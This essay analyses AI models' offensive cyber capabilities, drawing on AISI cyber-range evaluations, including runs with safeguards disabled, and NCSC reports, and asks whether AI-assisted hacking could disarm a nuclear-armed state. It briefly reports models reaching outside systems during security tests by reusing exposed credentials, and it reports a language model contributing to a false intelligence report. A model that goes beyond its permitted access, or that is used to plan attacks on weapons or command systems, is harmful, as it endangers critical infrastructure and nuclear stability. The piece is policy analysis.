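AISI tests intrusion on "cyber ranges", which are complete simulated networks. The model has to plan an attack, link many steps together and recover when one fails.

The Last Ones is a range that represents a small, weakly defended company network, with a weak route that AISI left in on purpose. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to finish, though it completed 22 steps on average, according to a summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could do before April 2025. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos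 solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in May.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted route. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

| Range | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
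| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) stresses that AISI had disabled the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping hackers. A government with its own arrangement with a laboratory might not face those safeguards either. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and cost about $50.

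Twelve successes in twelve runs is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the model nearly always succeeds. A model that succeeded only 78 percent of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's limits well. Zero Energy had automated defences, but no security team was watching or responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. AISI describes this as assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

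That head start removes the hardest step in attacking an isolated military network, though it may not matter much for an attack on an ordinary company. At Natanz a person carried the code in, and Russia's hackers got into Ukrtelecom with the login of an employee in occupied territory. A model could do the work that followed in either case, but not the physical entry or the occupation of territory that made access possible.

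Models have also broken into real systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. This is stronger evidence of how careless many owners are than of what a model could do to a guarded network.

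AI models have improved very quickly at cyber tasks. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task they could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is about a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the arguments of sceptics who suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's abilities. The Zero Energy results have made that dispute largely moot, because a government tester has now found even greater abilities in a rival's models.

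Anthropic has also improved Mythos several times. In September it described Mythos 5.1 and a sister model, Fable 5.1, as its strongest yet at hacking, and in November it announced their successors in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is the same model as Mythos with safeguards against misuse, and only approved organisations can use Mythos. AISI has not yet published a Zero Energy result for either, so nobody can compare them fairly with Astra.

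### Building and testing a payload

An attacker who has broken into a network still needs a payload to make a radar fail, and AI can probably write much of the code. In AISI's Zero Energy range, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

The public test closest to a weapons plant is Cooling Tower, which Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* says represents an industrial control system. It is good evidence that models can get beyond office computers. But the test is a simulation, without the gas, heat and ageing metal of a real plant, which is why Stuxnet's developers probably needed real centrifuges to test on.

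Simulation makes rehearsal cheap. At $168 a run, an attacker could rehearse on a copy of the target 300 times for about $50,000, which is more rehearsal than most military operations get. If all 300 runs succeeded, the attacker could be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 1 percent, but only against the copy. AISI needed five months to build a fictional network in which it could choose every detail, but an attacker would have to match the details of a real one, including some that the enemy hides.

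### Keeping access

Models have improved much less at hiding than at finding and exploiting flaws. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 52. In a comparable set of tests on finding and exploiting flaws, success rose from 85 to 100 percent between the same two models.

Being able to make many attempts is of limited use if defenders notice them. Suppose each attempt to enter a network has a 10 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of alerting the owner, who then shuts the attacker out. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker has only a 50 percent chance of getting in before being noticed. If the chance of alerting the owner falls to 1 percent per attempt, the chance of getting in rises to 91 percent.

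After breaking in, an attacker may also have to keep code meant to stop a missile in place for years. None of these tests required a model to do anything like that, and Thesis9 notes that Zero Energy could not show whether a model would keep its access on a live network. AI could help a state monitor hundreds of footholds and repair the ones that break, but it may have no way to reach those on an isolated network.

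### Confirming the effect

A model in a test can usually check whether it has succeeded. Irregular gave each of its challenges a verifiable goal, and a failed attempt has few consequences, so the model can try something else.

A commander who has sent code into an enemy radar gets no direct confirmation that it worked. AI might sort through intercepted messages and satellite pictures faster than analysts can, and might notice that a battery has stopped reporting. But the battery may have stopped because its crew is hiding, and pictures can mislead, as when Ukraine fooled Russian planners with photographs of wrecked hangars. Faster analysis helps only if someone has collected the evidence needed to determine whether a radar is broken or just switched off.

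### What attackers have done with AI so far

Outside the laboratories, AI has mostly made familiar attacks cheaper. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were pairing cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with automated hacking tools that security testers had developed for legitimate use. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these tools, Artex.

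The NCSC found that the tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and learned immediately from failure. It also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were noisy, so they were easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

This is the best evidence on large-scale use, but it mainly concerns attackers who use whatever models they can get. A state with access to the best models could do more. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published a week later on the same day as AISI's Zero Energy results, has a more urgent tone, as its title suggests.

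The US military wants to use AI in this way. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in September 2026 officials previewed a cyber strategy that emphasised offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. The military was also reorganising its cyber forces at the time. These plans are not evidence that an AI-assisted attack has disabled a weapon.

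### Codes and signatures

Breaking an enemy's codes would be a more radical advance. Computers use digital signatures to check that a message or software update comes from the right sender. Stuxnet's developers got past such a check with stolen certificates. An attacker who could forge signatures would not need to steal certificates, and might deceive every system that relied on the same signature method.

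Breaking a signature method would not give an attacker access to every weapon. A forged order would still have to reach the machine. Two military units can also protect their messages with a secret key they exchanged in advance, which the attacker would not get by breaking the signature method.

### Labour, secrets and the case for more

If AI speeds up only part of an operation, the other parts limit how much time it can save. Suppose an operation takes three years of programming and then two years of recruiting an agent, stealing plans and testing on real equipment. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the total falls from five years to 2.3. Making it a thousand times faster instead would save less than four additional months. AI might have sped up Stuxnet even less, since Slayton thinks its main expense was espionage.

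AI could well shorten the other two years too, because some secrets can be inferred. Langner, a single consultant with other work to do, worked out much of the design of Natanz from Iranian television footage. A model could compare every photograph, purchase order and intercepted call for hundreds of sites at once, and might work out details that now require a spy.

AI could also make up for missing knowledge with computing power. If the attacker does not know which of several radios a battery uses, or how its network is laid out, a model could build a thousand versions of the target to cover the possibilities and keep only a payload that works on all of them. AI could also let a state run many operations at once. A state that once had the staff to target two suppliers might target fifty, and would need only a few of them to be careless.

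Inference is the most convincing part of this case, because analysts already do it and AI would do more of it. Simulation is less convincing, because all thousand versions would leave out anything the attacker failed to imagine, such as a reserve radio mode that the enemy keeps off the air in peacetime. Running many operations increases the chance of getting in somewhere, but it also increases the chance that the enemy will discover one and then search for the others.

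Physical access is the hardest part of such an operation to replace with AI. AI might identify an engineer worth recruiting or a supplier worth infiltrating, but somebody still has to approach the engineer, and the supplier's next delivery may be two years away. Real-world testing is also hard to replace, because no rehearsal on a copy can prove what the enemy's own equipment will do during the attack.

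### The defender's side

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, by Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn, examines whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the general character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI might affect each one. He found 44 likely effects but no single answer, and he calls his assessments preliminary.

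Some of the attackers' advantages that Lohn lists apply poorly to attacks on weapons. He notes that attackers can choose their targets and need only one success, which is true of criminals, who can move on from a well-protected company. But a commander who has to get aircraft past a particular air-defence network cannot choose an easier one, and breaking into one battery's computer does not stop the others unless they share a flaw or a command post.

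Defenders also have the real machine and usually its source code. They can openly use a model to search for flaws, and they can test repairs on the machine itself. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received fixes for more than a thousand in a month. He said AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Each repair may also disable a cyberweapon that some government was saving.

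AI can replace weak software altogether. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The flaws Irregular reported in the database and the browser were both memory errors. Some newer programming languages largely prevent such errors, so rewriting old programs in those languages could remove many undiscovered flaws.

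A stronger protection is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program does what its specification requires. Such proofs used to take experts so long that few programs had them. The new Claude models wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic, which suggests that writing such proofs is becoming much quicker. But a correct program can still carry out an attacker's commands, as Viasat's modems and the controllers at Natanz did. A proof would have helped there only if the specification had required the equipment to check who sent the commands, and even that check fails if the attacker has a genuine password.

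AI could also improve detection. Futurescot reports that the NCSC wants "red" AI agents to look for weaknesses while "blue" ones find and contain intruders in real time, though this is mostly an aspiration for now. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official there, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. He does not think autonomous defences are mature enough to rely on, and he expects AI to help attackers more, at least in the short term.

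Chismon makes a good point that, on ordinary networks, an AI agent's mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker loses little if its agent crashes a stranger's server, but a defender's agent that mistakenly shuts down a hospital causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. In an attack on weapons, the attacker needs reliability too, because aircrews may be depending on the attack to disable a radar. That should make the attacking commanders almost as cautious as the radar's owners about letting an AI agent act alone.

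Installing the repairs may be the defenders' biggest problem. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. A phone can install one overnight, but an air-defence unit may have to test the new software, carry it to an isolated network and take a radar out of service. AI can write the repair in an hour, but the radar may stay exposed for another year, during which an enemy with a similar model may find the same flaw.

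## What disarming a nuclear-armed peer would require

A radar whose software goes unrepaired for a year is a good target for a state that wants to fly aircraft past it. Disabling that radar would not prevent nuclear retaliation, because no peer state's deterrent depends on a single radar. Arguments about AI and war often conflate these two aims.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its rivals while nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance itself. One of its examples of subnuclear dominance is a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The weapons it says might bring a monopoly include sensors that expose submarines and a missile defence that works, but not code that disables launchers.

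### Blinding a peer for a few hours

In a conventional war, an attacker can gain a lot from partial success. More than four in five Russian cruise missiles got through in the first phase of the 2022 invasion, when many Ukrainian batteries were fighting alone. An attacker that could isolate a peer's air defence batteries in the same way for six hours could destroy many airfields and ships, even if some batteries kept firing. If the attempt failed, the attacker would lose more aircraft and missiles than it had hoped.

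AI may help with this aim in less dramatic ways. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicts that AI hacking will cause continual low-level trouble for American military networks and supply lines rather than a single decisive strike. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that a state with far better AI might win proxy wars while its rival's nuclear arsenal remained intact. They point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

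An attack with a limited aim can still carry a large risk. Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a great many non-nuclear networks and sensors feed information into the American nuclear command system. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, thinks nuclear and non-nuclear systems are even harder to separate in some other nuclear states. An attacker that shuts down a Chinese radar to protect its bombers might also remove part of China's warning of a nuclear attack, and Chinese officers could not easily tell which effect the attacker had intended.

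### Three hundred launchers

Suppose a peer has 300 nuclear launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. On average, 3 launchers survive (300 × 0.01). The chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

| Chance of disabling each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | About 2 in 100 trillion |
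| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

For a 95 percent chance that no launcher survives, each attack could have at most about a 1 in 5,850 chance of failing. Iran, which is not a peer, still had about half of its launchers after five weeks of bombing, according to the American estimate.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that missile defence lowers the standard the strike must meet, because interceptors can stop some of the missiles that survive it. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and interceptors stop half of the missiles, the chance that none gets through rises from 5 percent to 22 percent.

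Strategists disagree about how complete a strike has to be. Sam Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025 that most academics think even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do so much damage that the exact number of surviving weapons hardly matters. The US government, he said, has long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

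The two views seem to fit different decisions. A leader considering starting a war has to compare the damage from three surviving launchers with peace. A leader convinced that the enemy is about to fire compares it with the damage from 300 launchers, and might settle for partial success. Even so, one of the three could be a submarine, which Winter-Levy says can carry as many as 200 warheads.

### What the launchers might share

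The table's figures apply to an attacker who needs a separate success against each launcher. If all 300 launchers instead run the same program with the same flaw, and a payload exploiting it has a 90 percent chance of working, then either all of them fail or none do. The chance that no launcher survives rises from 5 percent to 90 percent, even though the payload is less reliable. But the average number of survivors also rises, from three to 30, because one time in ten the entire force survives.

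To disarm a peer, a cyberattack would have to cause something like this common-mode failure. Whether it could depends on what the parts of Russia's or China's nuclear forces have in common.

Some land-based and submarine-launched missiles share suppliers. Russia's Topol-M and Yars land-based missiles and its Bulava submarine missile come from one design institute in Moscow and one factory, at Votkinsk. China's JL-2 submarine missile derives from the land-based DF-31. A sabotaged component from Votkinsk could in principle end up in missiles on both trucks and submarines, but it would not affect Russia's bombers or the missiles that another Russian bureau designs.

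Launch-control computers may share software, in which case one flaw could affect many of them. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Claude Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But outsiders do not know how many launch-control computers run commercial operating systems, and Winter-Levy expects nuclear states to use different software in their back-up systems, where those systems are digital at all.

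An attacker could also target launch codes. Crews check that an order is genuine by comparing it with codes from a central authority. An attacker that corrupted the codes at their source might cause every crew to reject a real order. But it would have to get into one of the best-guarded offices in the country, and it could not alter codes that crews already held on paper in a safe.

In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, about a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. The Air Force blamed faulty hardware and said that crews in aircraft could still have launched the missiles. Inkstick's *Can You Hack a Nuke* considers how hard it would be for an enemy to cause a similar failure on purpose. The incident is decent evidence that one fault in shared equipment can affect many missiles at once, but to prevent a launch, an attacker would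 also have needed to stop the aircraft.

### Five ways to send an order

An attacker could try to block the launch order instead of disabling the launchers. Suppose the order can travel by five routes, such as buried cable, satellite, aircraft and two kinds of radio, and an attack on each route has a 90 percent chance of working. If the routes fail independently, all five fail 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and the order gets through the other 41 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of blocking the order, the attacker would need about a 99 percent chance of success on each route.

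The attacker's odds would improve if the routes shared equipment. If all five pass through one building, one successful attack there could block them all. But the attacker also has to know how many routes exist. If its spies have missed a working sixth, the order still gets through.

The routes also have to stay blocked. If engineers have a 1 percent chance of restoring at least one of them in any given hour, the order has a 79 percent chance of staying blocked for a full day but only an 18 percent chance of staying blocked for a week. Winter-Levy therefore thinks of cyber attack mainly as a way to give the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and mobile launchers, which it would still have to find and destroy.

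### What American auditors found

The best public evidence that a peer's weapons are vulnerable is a report on American ones, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, published in October 2018 by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. It reports that between 2012 and 2017, Pentagon testers found flaws in nearly all the major weapons programmes they tested, and that these flaws could stop a weapon from doing its job. One team of two got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team could watch the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system.

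The owners often failed to notice test intrusions or fix known flaws. One programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

The testers had some advantages over a foreign state. The weapons were still in development, and some tests covered people with physical access. One weapon kept out remote intruders but not insiders or visitors. But the testers mostly used simple tools, and GAO thought the tests were too limited to reveal the full extent of the problem. GAO did not name the weapons, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were nuclear.

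American weapons programmes have not clearly become more careful since. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), fewer of the largest programmes completed key cybersecurity assessments on time than in the previous year. Only four of 19 fast-track programmes had done so or planned to. The programme to give the B-52 bomber new engines, which supports its nuclear role, plans to run two key cybersecurity tests after production begins, when flaws are harder to fix.

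In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to cut its staff, as a separate GAO report (2026) describes. GAO found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Judging by the audits, Russian and Chinese weapons probably have such flaws too, although neither country publishes comparable reports. But the audits mostly describe different flaws in different weapons. An attacker would have to exploit those one at a time, which is the case covered by the table of 300 launchers. Evidence of one shared flaw that would allow a disarming strike is much rarer, and the evidence about nuclear command is secret. The Pentagon's inspector general has released no part of its *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command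 and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which concerns control of those forces after a nuclear attack.

### Three hundred tests

An attacker also needs to know how reliable its payload is. If the payload's true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of it passing *n* independent tests without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at 299 tests. The attacker therefore needs about 300 tests without a failure to be 95 percent sure that the failure rate is below 1 percent. At the same confidence level, ten tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of one in four. The attack on 300 separate launchers required a payload that fails less than once in 5,850 attempts, and showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 17,500 tests without a failure.

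AI makes it easier to rehearse an attack on a copy of the victim's network, but the attacker still has to know that the copy is accurate. Winter-Levy points out that the attacker cannot test the payload on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a first strike. Shanahan writes that no existing model or simulation captures the whole American nuclear command system in a real crisis. A foreign attacker would find that system even harder to model, because it would be working from stolen fragments, while the Americans can inspect the system themselves.

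The 300-test rule may be stricter than necessary, because it assumes that an attacker can learn whether a payload works only by testing it. An AI model with a launcher's exact software might be able to prove that a payload would stop the launcher from firing, which would remove most of the need for repeated tests. But the proof would apply only if every launcher ran that software on the day of the attack and no crew had another way to fire.

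Governments may also trust an AI model's answer before anyone has checked it. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report that spring. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, players likewise tended to trust an untested attack.

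### Old weapons, submarines and trucks

A peer's nuclear weapons vary widely in age and design, and some barely depend on computers. Goldstein and Salib note that the first nuclear bombs contained no computing equipment and that long-range missiles can run on 1950s technology. They argue that because the weapons are not on a network, nobody can hack them directly.

Stuxnet reached machines with no internet connection, so isolation alone may not protect nuclear weapons from cyberattack. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that American nuclear weapons now contain information technology, and that the agency responsible for them was still trying to list which systems might be vulnerable. But even an attacker who could get into all of these weapons would probably need different malicious code for silos, bombers and submarines.

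A missile submarine on patrol is the hardest case. Its weapons do not need an outside network, so an attacker would have to get code aboard before it sailed, or else find the submarine and sink it. Finding it is difficult because seawater blocks radar, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. During the Cold War, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to Winter-Levy, the Navy still never came close to being able to carry out a disarming strike.

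Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding these in satellite images, which could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb. Lalwani answers that many countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads or build decoys without matching its rival's AI. An attacker that saw through 99 percent of the decoys would still have to deal with the remaining trucks.

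### Orders after headquarters has gone

Lalwani says the American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and underground posts. Shanahan counts over 100 that belong to the Air Force alone. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres down, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. An attacker would not necessarily have to disable every part, since a warning radar cannot send a launch order, but the number of parts makes it hard for the attacker to be sure which ones are safe to leave working.

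Some states have also planned for the loss of their headquarters. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate. Cutting Britain's communications would therefore not disarm a submarine at sea, and its captain might take a long silence as evidence that the country had been destroyed.

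The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if a strike destroyed its leadership. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, but former Soviet officers have said that people still had a role in the decision. In their account, leaders first had to switch the system on. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast the firing order as they flew. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but little is publicly known about its current condition.

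If that account is right, a cyber attack alone would not trigger Perimeter, because it would cause no nuclear explosions. If the attacker then launched nuclear strikes on Russian silos, those explosions could trigger it. The attacker would therefore have to disable Perimeter as well as the ordinary command links, probably without ever having seen Perimeter's software.

A threatened state could go further and build a system like the one Goldstein and Salib imagine, which fires unless it receives a coded instruction to hold at regular intervals. Blocking communications with such a system would cause the launch that the attacker wanted to prevent. An accidental failure, such as a broken radio, could also start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, which gives governments another reason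 to consider it.

### Volt Typhoon and the risk of discovery

China has shown that a state can stay inside a peer's networks for years. In May 2023 Microsoft and several Western governments exposed a group of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. The group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam, where the United States has important military bases. It relied largely on stolen passwords and administrative tools already in the networks, so its activity looked much like that of ordinary staff.

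In February 2024 American agencies reported that the hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, and judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied responsibility.

The Volt Typhoon intrusions are strong evidence that patient hackers can get into the civilian infrastructure that a peer's army depends on for fuel, transport and communications. They support the argument that a cyber attack could slow American forces on their way to a war over Taiwan. They are much weaker evidence that hackers could disable nuclear weapons. Public reports do not show that Volt Typhoon reached a launcher or a nuclear command link, and nobody knows how much it could have disrupted, because it never carried out the attack.

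The Americans also found the intrusion. They may have missed others, but a disarming strike would need hidden access to many systems at the same time, and the chance that the owner discovers at least one intrusion rises with the number of systems and with time. If an attacker has code in 50 systems and each piece has a 1 percent chance of discovery in a year, the owner has a 39 percent chance of finding at least one in the first year and a 92 percent chance over five years. One discovery would give the owner a reason to search all its other systems.

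The owner might also decide to fire early. Many nuclear states have a policy of launch on warning, retaliating when sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) predicts that states that fear for their nuclear forces will rely on this policy more, or lower their threshold for using nuclear weapons. An attacker would then have to disable the warning system as well as the launchers.

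A state that finds hostile code in its command system may still hesitate to start a nuclear war over it, and Trinkunas and Lin worry that an attacker might count on this. There is some precedent for such restraint. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Russian doctrine had threatened a possible nuclear response to conventional attacks on strategic forces. Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear-capable forces anyway, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The comparison is limited, because the Ukrainian attack left Russia with plenty of other ways to retaliate.

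### Code or cheap hardware

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, takes the possibility of a disarming strike seriously but does not expect hacking to be the main cause. He lists six things the attacker would have to do: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He argues that cost has put all this out of reach, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build.

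A state with that advantage could afford large fleets of radar satellites, which might detect the faint wakes of submarines, and underwater drones to follow the submarines. It could also put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems "outright", though attackers might use flaws found by AI to confuse or delay them. If he is right, the history of cyber attacks is only modestly relevant to whether AI could undermine deterrence.

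Pimpale's cost estimate looks optimistic on his own figures. He examines two American rocket companies, where research and development take 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI made both free, 31 to 51 percent of the companies' costs would remain, including welding, assembly and materials. Their costs would therefore fall by a factor of two or three, rather than the ten he estimates. Pimpale replies in part that bought components are overpriced too. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Cheaper components would help, but a tenfold saving would also require most of the production costs to fall.

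Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and also the hardest to assess. They doubt it would be enough, because the systems have back-ups, long-term access risks discovery, and nobody can test the payload on the real target. They wrote before the AI hacking results of 2026, which make it more likely that an attacker could find a way in but do little to weaken their points about back-ups and testing.

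Hendrycks and colleagues think that in the meantime rivals would sabotage an AI project that seemed about to give one country a strategic monopoly, by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. They consider such sabotage relatively easy. Pimpale agrees that a lagging state could try this, but only before its rival has trained the most capable models. A data centre is an easier target than a submarine fleet, but an attempt to sabotage one could start the war that both sides wanted to deter.

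Much of the disagreement is about time. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether a state can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Interceptors and satellites take years to build, and rivals can see them being deployed. Pimpale answers that a rival might see them and still be unable to afford enough new silos and submarines to keep up.

Software gives less warning. Winter-Levy notes that a country could suddenly become much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects without anyone outside noticing. The same could be true of hacking. A rival unaware of such an advantage might not have added a back-up radio or changed its launch procedures.
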